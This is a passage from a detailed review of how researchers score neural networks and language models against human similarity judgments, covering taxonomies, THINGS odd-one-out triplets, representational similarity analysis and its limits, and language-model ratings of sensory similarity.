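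Nava and Wyart mainly argue that the geometry has a simpler source. They measured how much more often two words appear near each other in text than they would by chance, and found that this excess shrinks quickly with distance in WordNet. On their fitted curve, it is 0.57 for words one link apart, 0.17 at two links and 0.01 at four. From this curve alone, they predicted the main axes along which word vectors should vary. In the organism tree, one axis mostly reflects depth, the next separates plants from animals, and finer ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They then sampled thousands of small trees from WordNet and compared the predictions with vectors from Gemma and from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on its neighbours in text. Both sets of vectors matched the predictions far better than they did with shuffled labels. Vectors that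 Nava and Wyart built from the fitted curve alone also came close to passing Park and colleagues' right-angle test.

This removes a reason to think that a good score against WordNet shows that the model has a mechanism specifically for handling hierarchies, though it doesn't lower the score itself.

Park and colleagues' method also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) extend the search to multi-token names such as Babe Ruth, whose parent concept is baseball player. They fit a linear map from a child concept's activations in an earlier layer to its parent's activations in a later layer. Such maps can predict the parent.

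*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) connects taxonomies with feature lists. It starts from the idea that a subconcept has all the attributes of the concept above it, so a robin has every attribute that all birds share. The researchers estimated a direction for each attribute and inferred that one concept falls under another if its vector points strongly along the directions of the other's attributes. The links recovered this way had an F1 score of up to 77.1 on WordNet's animals, where 100 would mean finding every true link and no false ones. However, when the researchers asked for a category covering both dog and wolf, the answers included "predator", which describes how the animals live, while the nearest category they share in WordNet is "canine". A model can therefore lose points against a taxonomy for an answer that many people would accept.

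### Do the references agree?

If feature lists and similarity judgments gave the same similarity structure, it would hardly matter which one a researcher used. Suresh and colleagues tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, all from the Leuven norms. They used three tasks:

- The feature lists came from the Leuven norms, so Belgian students had produced them in Dutch.
- For the triplets, 18 American crowd workers saw a word in English and chose which of two others was closer to it in meaning. Each made 200 choices.
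- For the ratings, another 10 American workers rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

Suresh and colleagues compared the resulting structures with a squared Procrustes correlation, which measures how much of the variation in one arrangement of points another can reproduce after the best rotation and rescaling. The correlation was 0.96 between the feature lists and triplets, 0.84 between the feature lists and ratings, and 0.72 between the triplets and ratings. They conclude that human concepts are remarkably robust to differences in task, language and culture. However, the lowest figure comes from two tasks in the same language and country, so the task seems to have mattered more than the language here.

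The test was easy, however, because tools and reptiles are so different that any sensible arrangement will put them far apart, and that gap alone can produce high agreement. In 52 percent of possible triplets, exactly one of the two options is the same kind of thing as the reference word. If people always chose that option, someone who did the same and guessed in the remaining triplets would match their choices about 76 percent of the time. Suresh and colleagues' map of the human choices predicted 75 percent of new ones, which was also the average agreement between participants. The triplets may therefore contain little information beyond the difference between tools and reptiles. Suresh and colleagues also note that the human structures separate living from nonliving things strongly and show comparatively little detail within each group.

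They then gave GPT-3 the same tasks. The table shows how much variance each GPT-3 structure shared with each human structure.

| GPT-3's task | People's feature lists | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's feature lists, after the yes-or-no check, match the human structures about as well as the human structures match one another. Its ratings don't match them as well, and they share less than half their variance with its own feature lists and triplets. The feature lists and triplets share 0.72 of their variance with each other, equal to the lowest human figure but well below the 0.96 for people on the same two tasks. Two FLAN models from Google, which did only the triplets and ratings, also agreed poorly across tasks. Asking models to reason step by step brought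 them closer to people but made only some of them more consistent across tasks.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that people use a common conceptual core for every task, and that language models may lack one. A simpler explanation is that these models were bad at some of the tasks. Both FLAN models judged a shovel to be more similar to an alligator than to a spanner, and one of them, asked to choose between a caiman and a crocodile, answered "Dangerous". A model that can't use a seven-point scale will give incoherent ratings even if its concepts are well organised. The comparison also favours people, because each human structure pools the answers of many participants, which averages out much of their noise. No participant did all three tasks, so the experiment can't show how consistent one person would be across them.

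These models are also several generations old, and later evidence suggests a more stable structure. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of objects from the THINGS database and had it supply the word for each. They varied the number of solved examples before each description and compared the dissimilarity matrices of the model's internal states. The matrix from one example correlated at 0.80 with the matrix from 120 examples, and the matrix from 24 examples correlated with it at 0.97. This makes the lack of a common core less likely, but it doesn't repeat the test that GPT-3 failed, because the task stayed the same and a model with stable internal states could still give ratings that disagree with feature lists.

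### Which people?

Everyone separates lizards from lawn mowers, but people are more likely to differ over finer comparisons, such as whether a penguin is more like a seal or a sparrow.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and feature judgments for words in two domains and looked for clusters of people who seemed to share a concept. A sample will miss the rarer variants of a concept, so they estimated the total number with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from the ones they have caught. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinct variants in the population, and that people greatly overestimate how many others share their own.

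People can also disagree because an item is ambiguous, meaning that it lies near the boundary of a category and is hard for anyone to label. *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, by Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, distinguishes this ambiguity from differences in people's concepts. The distinction affects how to interpret a noise ceiling. Clearer pictures should reduce disagreement about borderline items and raise the ceiling, but they won't stop people with different concepts from disagreeing.

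Some differences come from the senses, as with colour-blind participants, and others from people's occupations. Douglas Medin and colleagues had tree experts sort tree species for *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts* (1997). Taxonomists and park maintenance workers both sorted mainly by the trees' form, though they weighted features differently. Landscapers sorted by what the trees were good for. When the experts judged how far a property of some trees would extend to others, the taxonomists' and maintenance workers' answers followed their own sorting, but the landscapers' answers didn't. Landscapers apparently have at least two ways of organising trees, and the task determines which one a researcher sees.

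In *The Tree of Life* (1997), Alejandro López and colleagues compared American students with Itza' Maya in Guatemala. Members of each group largely agreed on how to sort local mammals, and both groups' sortings resembled the scientific classification. The groups differed more in how they reasoned about the animals. The Americans tended to expect a disease to spread further if the animals known to have it were very different from one another, while the Itza' relied more on ecology, such as how the animals might come into contact. This is good evidence that some of the structure in similarity judgments is common across cultures, but the evidence is limited to animals, which fall into unusually clear natural groups.

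Any reference made of words also depends on the language they come from. *Do words reveal concepts?* reports an experiment in which speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese named videos of people walking, running and moving in other ways, and judged how similar the movements were. Languages divide up these movements very differently. In the combined data from all four groups, the naming and the similarity judgments converged on a structure that no list of words would have suggested. WordNet's hierarchy is built on English vocabulary, so we can't assume it shows how even English speakers see the things those words name.

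Recent work tries to model individuals. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, used data from eight people who had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity in a 45-minute session. They started with DreamSim, a network fitted to many people's similarity judgments, which represents each image as 1,792 numbers. They then learned a separate set of weights on those numbers for each participant, so the weights vary between people as they vary between contexts in Nosofsky's model.

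Chong and colleagues then used these personal versions of DreamSim to adjust networks that predict each participant's brain responses to images. Adjusting the networks with the general version also brought them closer to people's judgments, but the personal versions gave the best match overall, and only they reproduced which participants judged alike. The result is preliminary because it comes from eight people, but it fits the evidence from the repeated THINGS triplets that people differ in stable ways.

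### What a claim of human-like structure has to specify

In Suresh and colleagues' data, GPT-3's checked feature lists for 30 tools and reptiles share 89 percent of their variance with feature lists from Belgian students. The same model's ratings share 14 percent of their variance with American workers' triplet choices. The claim that GPT-3 organises concepts as people do is therefore too vague to be right or wrong, and anyone who reports only one of these figures has to say which task the people did and which the model did.

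The choice of items matters as much. Of the 435 pairs in that study, 225 join a tool to a reptile, 105 join two tools and 105 join two reptiles. A researcher could report agreement separately for each group. A network that did well only on the mixed pairs would have learned a distinction that almost any network learns. Another worry for language models is that their training text may include published norms.

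Researchers who claim that a network matches human similarity judgments should also state whether the reference is a group average or an individual, and how well people themselves match it. Suppose the typical person's similarity matrix correlates at 0.6 with the average of everyone else's. A network that scores 0.6 against that average is as close to it as a typical person is. A network that scores 0.9 is closer than most people are, perhaps because it lacks individuals' particular habits of judgment. The higher score is better if the aim is to model the population average, but not necessarily if the aim is to model an individual.

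A network that matches a taxonomy such as WordNet resembles the work of the people who compiled it. To call the network human-like in a wider sense, a researcher also has to show that the people in question sort things the same way. This can't be assumed, since Medin's landscapers didn't sort trees by botanical kinds.

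## Scoring image networks as trained

Researchers can give a network the same odd-one-out task as people. They run three pictures through it, use its activations to work out which picture is least like the other two, and check whether a person who saw the same three picked the same one. The network's score is the share of choices that match. This score measures the raw match if researchers use the network as trained, and the fitted match if they first adjust it with human judgments.

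### From a layer to a choice

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues scored more than 70 image networks against the first collection of THINGS choices. They first had to choose which layer of each network to score. A network that classifies pictures ends with a layer that has one unit per category, and the layer before it holds a more general description of the picture. For networks trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the team tried both layers and reported the better score. Earlier layers scored worse.

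They then computed the cosine similarity of each pair of pictures, which is the dot product of the two activation vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The pair with the highest value counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

The choice of similarity measure can change which item is the odd one out. In the toy network with two units, the dolphin was at (2, 1), the shark at (0, 1) and the cow at (10, 1). The cosine is 0.93 for dolphin and cow, 0.45 for dolphin and shark, and 0.10 for shark and cow, so the shark is the odd one out. By straight-line distance, the dolphin and shark are closest, so the cow is the odd one out. The measures disagree because cosine ignores vector length, and the cow's vector points in a similar direction to the dolphin's but is much longer.

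Muttenthaler and colleagues preferred the cosine to the plain dot product because it nearly always matched people's judgments as well or better. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show that the cosine captures how the network uses its activations. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (Grujičić, 2024) raises this problem for comparisons between networks and brains, where researchers choose between correlation and straight-line distance without showing which one matters for recognising objects. Grujičić suggests checking whether networks that score as similar on a given measure also make similar mistakes.

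### Better classifiers, but no better match

The table gives some of Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, in percent. For both kinds of match, chance is 33 and the noise ceiling is about 67. ImageNet accuracy is the share of new photographs that a network labels correctly. The last column gives the fitted match after a correction explained below.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Raw match | Fitted match |
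|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet labels | 71.6 | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, cosine softmax | ImageNet labels | 77.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet pictures, no labels | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| Barlow Twins | ImageNet pictures, no labels | 71.8 | 42.4 | 50.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Pictures with captions | 83.9 | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled pictures | 89.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |

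Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with the raw match, so it accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in match (0.099 squared). The number of adjustable weights didn't predict the match either.

To separate the possible causes, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks that differ in only one respect. Sixteen networks had different architectures (arrangements of layers and connections) but the same training objective (the quantity that training optimizes), and they matched human judgments about equally well. Inception-V1 and NASNet-L, for instance, are 7 points apart on ImageNet but scored 50.4 and 51.7 percent on the THINGS triplets.

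The result was very different when the architecture stayed the same and the training objective changed. ResNet-50 scored 45.8 percent with label smoothing, which slightly blurs the training targets, and 52.8 percent with an objective based on cosines. The two versions differ by only a quarter of a point on ImageNet.

All sixteen networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so the finding about architecture may not hold for other kinds of network. Vision Transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another, scored as low as 37 percent when trained on ImageNet alone. Their training differed too, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the architecture.

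The advantage of large and varied training data is also less simple than the paper's summary suggests. Muttenthaler and colleagues concede that it is inconsistent in the raw scores and becomes clear only after the correction. ViT-G/14 has the highest raw match in the table, but CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, scores below AlexNet, a much older and smaller network.

Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE, a model of human choices, to find triplets on which people almost all agree. Despite CLIP's low average, it and the other networks trained on captioned pictures made almost no errors on these triplets, even without correction, while networks trained on ImageNet got 10 to 30 percent of them wrong. Most of CLIP's errors must therefore be on triplets where people are divided.

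### Correcting the weights

The correction is a linear transform that multiplies every activation vector by one fixed matrix, which can stretch, shrink and mix directions in the activation space. It works much like Nosofsky's context weights, except that it stays the same for every triplet. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose the matrix that made people's choices most probable under the softmax formula, with a penalty on large entries.

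They fitted the matrix on triplets made from two-thirds of the objects and tested it on triplets made from the other third. They discarded every triplet that mixed the two groups, which left about 433,000 for fitting and 54,000 for testing. The loss was worth it, because a matrix fitted on triplets containing the test objects could have captured details specific to those objects.

After the transform, ViT-G/14 and the networks trained on captions reached about 60 to 61.5 percent, around four-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. CLIP ViT-L/14 gained 14 points and AlexNet only 3. A linear transform can't add information that the activations lack, so CLIP's activations already contained much of the information needed to match human judgments, but weighted wrongly.

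VICE reaches 64 percent, and Muttenthaler and colleagues treat the remaining gap of 3 or 4 points as a sign that more data won't be enough. Their networks trained on captioned pictures had nearly the same fitted match, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Some of the gap may arise because VICE can predict choices only for pictures that appeared in its own training triplets, while the transformed networks were tested on new objects.

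The same matrix also improved the match on two other sets of human judgments, for which 20 people each had arranged 118 or 144 photographs on a screen. It had not been fitted to those people's judgments, so the improvement can't come only from habits specific to the odd-one-out task. Even so, the fitted match partly reflects the human data, because for a layer of 1,000 units the matrix has a million entries, all set using human choices. A high fitted match shows that people's distinctions can be recovered from the network, but not that the network organises pictures by them.

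Recovery also varies by topic. Food and animals were recovered well, but objects related to sport or royalty were not, especially in ImageNet networks.

### The same task with a different reference

Better classifiers may be no better at odd-one-out problems, regardless of who decides the correct answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues checked this with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories that its makers grouped into 20 superclasses. They built 50,000 triplets, each with two pictures from one superclass and one from another, such as two vehicles and something else, and counted the picture from the other superclass as the odd one out.

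On these triplets, ImageNet accuracy correlated with the score at 0.70. The procedure for reading a choice from the network was the same, so the format of the task can't explain the correlation of 0.099 on the human choices. Using only the superclasses would have suggested that better classifiers organise pictures better, although accuracy had almost no connection with matching human choices.

Both references come from people. The superclasses are a small taxonomy that resembles the labels ImageNet networks learn to produce, but people judging THINGS photographs could use any similarity they noticed.

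The control changes the pictures as well as the reference, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reference. Every CIFAR triplet contains two images from the same category, whereas many THINGS triplets contain three unrelated objects. A cleaner test would use only THINGS triplets in which exactly two objects share a category, and score the networks separately against human choices and category labels.

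### Where current networks stand

These scores are from 2022. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 newer and older models on 500 THINGS triplets. Fifteen were encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector, and they read the encoders' choices from cosines as before. The best was still a 2021 version of CLIP, at 49.8 percent. Google's SigLIP 2 scored 43.4 percent, and Meta's DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels, scored 43.2 percent. A Vision Transformer trained on labels scored 29.6 percent, no better than chance.

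Athreya and Malladi compared each model with the most common human choice and took 86.3 percent as the ceiling, based on how consistently people repeat their choices. Their scores therefore can't be compared directly with those that have a ceiling of 67 percent. With 500 triplets, each score is also uncertain by about 4 points either way. Still, the most common choice should be easier to predict than one random person's choice, so there is no sign here that encoders' raw match with human judgments has improved much.

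The other 30 models can answer questions about pictures in words, so Athreya and Malladi asked them for the odd one out. Of the 23 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ten beat the best encoder. None of the seven open models scored above the 39 percent that a model would get by always naming the same position. One of the seven, LLaVA-1.5, processes pictures with a CLIP network, so a model can apparently contain a useful similarity structure and still not use it when asked to pick the odd one out.

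The ranking of the encoders depends on the task. DINOv2 was the best at picking the odd colour out of three, while CLIP was unremarkable. Unadjusted DINOv2 scored 53.6 percent and the first SigLIP 47.1 percent on the triplets that Born and colleagues built from judgments made around a central picture. In Athreya and Malladi's results, SigLIP is slightly ahead at 45.6 percent, but the lead is within the margin of error.

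### Looking behind the score

Two systems can make the same choice for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for these reasons in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* by treating a network as another participant. The network was VGG-16, which many neuroscientists use as a model of vision. They computed its odd-one-out choices for 20 million random triplets, drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then fitted VICE separately to these choices and to 4.7 million human ones.

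The human choices gave 68 dimensions and the network's gave 70, and the two similarity matrices correlated at 0.55. Two raters, who didn't know which system each dimension came from, sorted the dimensions into visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed and unclear. Most human dimensions were semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. The same held for four other networks, including CLIP, though the difference was smaller for CLIP.

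The instructions might have caused this, since the THINGS participants had been told to focus on the objects. Mahner and colleagues gave 300 triplets to new participants, asking some to attend to the object and others to the whole image. The two groups agreed with each other about as well as the object group agreed with itself, so the instructions probably made little difference.

Some of the network's dimensions looked very much like human ones. To test whether people had labeled the dimensions correctly, Mahner and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each dimension's value from the network's activations, which let them score new pictures. They used it to map which parts of a photograph raised a dimension's value, and to produce pictures with an image generator that raised the value as much as possible. They also edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black or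 making bottles more curved. The results largely confirmed the labels.

The network seemed less similar to people when its dimensions were compared directly with human ones. The closest pairs correlated at up to 0.80, and the correlations fell steadily after that. On the dimension for animals, some photographs of animals scored high for people and very low for the network. Cages and mesh also scored high on the network's version. The network's dimension for string-like things included objects that weren't string-like at all.

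The two sets of results are compatible. If animals raise the "animal" dimension most, a generator that maximises it will produce animals, even though cages also raise it and some animals do not. To find these exceptions, someone has to go through the pictures on which the network and people disagree.

Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizable share of triplets, people and VGG-16 chose the same object, although different dimensions had driven their choices. An ordinary score counts each of these triplets in the network's favour.

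### One geometry from different features

The score can't show which features a system uses. Suppose one system registers only how glossy objects are and another registers only how round they are. Given a balloon, a light bulb and a brick, both pick the brick as the odd one out, because the other two are glossy and round. With enough objects that are either both glossy and round or neither, the two systems' dissimilarity matrices will match closely. But given a balloon, a tennis ball and a knife, the first system groups the balloon with the knife and the second groups it with the ball.

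Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, produced the same effect in full-sized networks. They trained one VGG-16 to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories and computed the distances between the categories in one of its late layers. Then they looked for ten positions on the picture, one for each category, whose distances from one another followed the same pattern. If the network placed dogs near cats and far from ships, the positions for those categories were arranged the same way.

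Next they added a single pixel to every photograph, at a position that depended on the photograph's category, and trained a second VGG-16 on the altered pictures. This network learned to rely on the pixel. It classified pictures perfectly when the pixel was present and little better than chance when it was absent. The pixel had no effect on the first network.

On pictures with the pixel, the two networks had an RSA score near the ceiling, about as high as the score for two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the researchers placed the pixels without regard to the first network's distances, and it was also low on pictures without the pixel. The high score therefore came from a match between the distances among categories and the distances among pixel positions.

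The planted pixels are artificial, and the researchers had to search for positions that would work, but they argue that real picture sets have a similar structure. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so a system that used only one of these features could produce nearly the same distances as a system that used another. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that such overlaps probably exist in the picture sets used so far. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations don't show whether these overlaps produced any particular published result.

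Some evidence comes from outside the simulations. Grujičić points out that certain networks recognise objects largely by texture, while people rely on shape. But those networks match the geometry of the human inferior temporal cortex about as well as other networks do.

Defenders of RSA can reply that geometry is what matters. Kriegeskorte and his colleague Jörn Diedrichsen regard it as an advantage that a dissimilarity matrix leaves out which neurons carry which information, because a later stage of processing can often draw the same distinctions whichever neurons carry it. Dujmović and colleagues agree about the neurons. But the matrix also leaves out which properties of the picture produced the distances, and a psychologist who asks whether people recognise things by shape or by surface wants to know those properties.

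A more radical defence is that an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states. On this view, two systems with the same geometry represent things in the same way by definition, and the pixel is irrelevant. But the two networks have the same geometry only on some pictures. A defender would have to say that they represent dogs alike when the pixel is there and differently when someone removes it, or require the geometries to match over a much wider range of pictures. The second option is more plausible, but then a high score on one set of photographs isn't enough to show that two systems represent things in the same way.

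In practice, both sides have reason to test networks on pictures in which the candidate features vary separately, as gloss and roundness do in the tennis ball and the knife. This is easy with two known features, but natural photographs vary in far more ways than anyone can list. Even if a researcher rules out every explanation that someone has thought of, the score may still depend on another.

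## Scoring language models by asking them and by reading their activations

An image encoder can't answer questions, so researchers have to compute its odd-one-out choices from its activations. With a language model, they can either prompt it with two words and a rating scale and record the number it returns, or run the words through it, save the activation vectors and compute the distances between them. Either procedure produces a dissimilarity matrix for RSA, and researchers often describe both as measuring the model's representations.

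### Why answers and distances can disagree

The distance between two vectors depends on every direction in a layer, including those that don't affect the answer to a particular question. Suppose a layer has two units. The first tracks how common a word is, and the second is 1 for sea animals and 0 for everything else. Dolphin is at (4, 1), shark at (8, 1) and cow at (9, 0). The distance is 1.4 between shark and cow, 4 between dolphin and shark, and 5.1 between dolphin and cow, so dolphin is the odd one out by distance. If the later layers use only the second unit when someone asks which animal doesn't belong, the model answers "cow".

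A model can also give a human-like answer without having human-like distances between its activation vectors. Many texts about music mention that notes an octave apart sound alike, and that one has twice the frequency of the other. A model that has learned this can rate 220 and 440 hertz as similar even if its vectors for the two numbers are far apart.

A model's answers also depend on its training, because after it has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give replies that people prefer. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, warn that such replies may not accurately reflect the model's internal representations. They describe an experiment in which GPT-4 often paired the name Julia with words like "home" and "wedding", and Ben with "office" and "management", but advised against stereotyping when asked directly whether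 women are poor at management. Both results are answers, so they show how much the model's replies depend on the question, but not how its internal states are organised.

To claim that a model judges similarity as people do, a researcher needs the model's answers, because the human reference also consists of answers. Claims that the model's internal states are organised in a human-like way require its activations, but these alone don't show that the model uses that organisation. As Ku and colleagues point out, a pattern in the activations may play no part in producing the behaviour, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

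Psychologists have inferred mental representations from similarity judgments for decades, and Ku and colleagues recommend doing the same with language models. This is the only option for many leading models, because their developers don't release the weights. A model's answers are some evidence of its representations, since the model must contain enough information to produce them. But the answers don't show where in the model that information is, or whether the distances between activations in any layer match the similarity judgments.

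### Ratings of sounds, colours and tastes

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pitches, loudness levels, colours, consonants, tastes and instrument timbres. The models received only text, such as a frequency in hertz for a note, a web colour code, or the word "quinine" for a taste. Each prompt explained a scale from 0 to 1, gave three pairs with their human ratings as examples, and ended with a new pair to rate. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human data, without measuring the models' activations.

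GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for colour and 0.57 for consonants. GPT-3.5 reached 0.89 for loudness, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. Four of the six human datasets came from earlier publications, which the models might have memorised, but the pitch and consonant ratings were new.

For these two new datasets, Marjieh and colleagues also measured split-half reliability, the correlation between the average ratings from two halves of the human data. It was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. They conclude that GPT-4 is on par with human performance, which is about right for pitch but too generous for consonants. When an average has reliability *r*, a perfect predictor of people's shared judgment would correlate with it at √*r*. For consonants this limit is 0.68, or about 0.79 if 0.46 describes only half of the data, because the full average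 is less noisy. GPT-4's 0.57 is below both. For pitch the limit is between 0.95 and 0.97, and GPT-4's 0.92 is close to it.

The models' pitch ratings also reproduced a known peculiarity of human hearing. The 25 tones were spaced a semitone apart and covered two octaves. Both people and models rated tones as less alike the further apart they were, except that similarity jumped at 12 semitones, or one octave. Multidimensional scaling of the models' ratings placed the tones on a spiral that completed one turn per octave.

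The three example ratings can't have taught the models this effect. In the published pitch prompt, the example pairs of tones are 4, 9 and 15 semitones apart and have ratings of 0.74, 0.46 and 0.20, so the ratings fall steadily with separation and no pair is an octave apart. The examples may have helped the models reproduce the decline, though. The decline probably accounts for much of the 0.92, because a simple rule that rates tones by their separation would also match people fairly well.

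When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it referred to octaves, frequency ratios and harmonic relations, so it may have applied music theory to the numbers in the prompt. This fits with Marjieh and colleagues treating their results as a lower bound on how much information about perception language contains. We can't tell from the ratings whether the model's internal states for tones also form a spiral.

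The language of the question also affects the answers. Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name 330 colours using a list of 15 names, once in English and once in Russian, which has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. Given the same colour codes, GPT-4 divided the blues differently in the two languages, much as native speakers do. But turquoise was GPT-4's main choice for 46 colours, compared with only 15 for people.

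### Odd-one-out answers by the million

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from two models for the 1,854 THINGS objects, about as many as in the human collection. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, identify the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received pictures. Du and colleagues then fitted SPoSE to each model's choices, as Hebart and colleagues had done with human choices.

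Du and colleagues found 66 dimensions in the models, the same number as the human choices had produced, and could label some of them, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for the human dimensions, including "food-related", "wood-related or brown", "tubular" and "decay-related or grainy". The matching count means little, because such counts vary with the data and the method. It matters more that many dimensions have recognisable meanings and that Du and colleagues found the models' dimensions to correspond to activity in brain regions that respond selectively to bodies, scenes and faces. They conclude that the models' object representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

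The dimensions are a compact description of the models' answers. Mahner and colleagues applied a similar method to VGG-16, but they computed the network's choices from its activations, so their dimensions describe one of its layers. ChatGPT-3.5's choices alone can't show whether its dimensions correspond to directions in its activation space or whether the model computes its choices in some other way.

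According to Xinhua (2025), models that also process images made choices more consistent with people's than models that process only text. This suggests that images help, but a text model and an image model from different companies also differ in many other ways.

Models and people can agree only modestly even when they judge the same things. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and human participants agreed on 47 percent of triplets of materials, where chance is 33 percent. GPT-4o's choices were more consistent with one another than people's, and a six-dimensional map accounted for all of them. Noise in GPT-4o's choices therefore can't explain the disagreement, although inconsistency among people probably explains some of it.

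Some analyses called "representational" use a model's answers rather than its activations. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. The sentences included idioms, jokes and slang like "This food is gas". For each kind of sentence, they averaged the ratings on each question and correlated the 40 averages from people with those from a model. They then ran an RSA using each sentence's 40 ratings as its vector.

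GPT-4 came closest to people on both measures. In Bollepally and colleagues' first experiment, the models generally agreed less well with people on the distance matrices than on the averages. The researchers suggest that similar outputs may arise from different underlying representations of language, but both measures use only outputs. The distance matrices retain differences between individual sentences that the averages hide, and this alone could produce the lower scores. The researchers also compared three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion weights, again using only outputs, and found that size made little difference to the distance matrices.

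### Concept vectors read from a model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured activations in the experiment where LLaMA3-70B supplied the word for a description. Descriptions avoid the ambiguity of words like "bat". An arrow followed each description, and they used the second-to-last layer's activations at the arrow as the model's vector for the concept. The model had learned only to predict text, so the concern about later training on preferred replies doesn't apply here.

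Solved examples before the description helped. With one example, the model supplied the right word for 79.5 percent of the THINGS objects, and with 24 it reached 89.5 percent. Xu, Zhang and colleagues then compared the concept vectors with three kinds of human data:

- SimLex-999 contains similarity ratings for 999 pairs of words. It distinguishes similarity from mere association, so words that only tend to occur together should get low ratings.
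- The THINGS categories are groups such as animals and food. The researchers left out one of 962 objects at a time, averaged the vectors of the remaining objects in each category, and assigned the missing object to the category with the nearest average.
- The odd-one-out choices come from people who saw photographs.

The table compares LLaMA3-70B with two older methods that give each word, or each sense of a word, one fixed vector. The SimLex figures are rank correlations, and the others are percentages.

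| Vectors | SimLex-999 | THINGS categories | Odd-one-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.776 | 90.6 | 52.4 |
| Word-sense vectors (DeConf) | 0.513 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Word vectors (FastText) | 0.464 | 77.9 | 43.5 |

Xu, Zhang and colleagues scored the older vectors with whichever similarity measure matched people best, so the comparison is fair to those methods. LLaMA3-70B's advantage is largest on SimLex-999 and much smaller on the odd-one-out choices, where the noise ceiling is about 68 percent. Its score on those choices, 52.4 percent, is still close to the 53.9 percent that ViT-G/14, the best raw scorer in the earlier table of image networks, achieved from pictures. Much of the information people use to compare photographed objects must therefore also be available in text. The model did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture.

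The vectors also contain information about particular properties. To rank animals by size, the researchers subtracted the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale and measured how far each animal lay along the resulting direction. Across 52 combinations of a category and a property, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. Ranking clothes by age was one of the few failures. This is further evidence that the human distinctions are present in the activations, though the researchers had to supply the two ends of each scale.

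The model computes the next word directly from its state at the arrow, but it could produce the right word without using that state's distances to other states in later reasoning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text. They also found that models whose concept distances resembled LLaMA3-70B's did better on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. This could mean that organising concepts this way is useful, or that larger and better-trained models improve on both measures.

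### Weaker agreement on the senses and the body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model ratings of about 4,442 words to see which aspects of meaning models share with people. The human ratings came from two published collections. They covered seven dimensions that don't refer to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is, along with six senses and five parts of the body used in actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the words under nearly the same instructions as the people.

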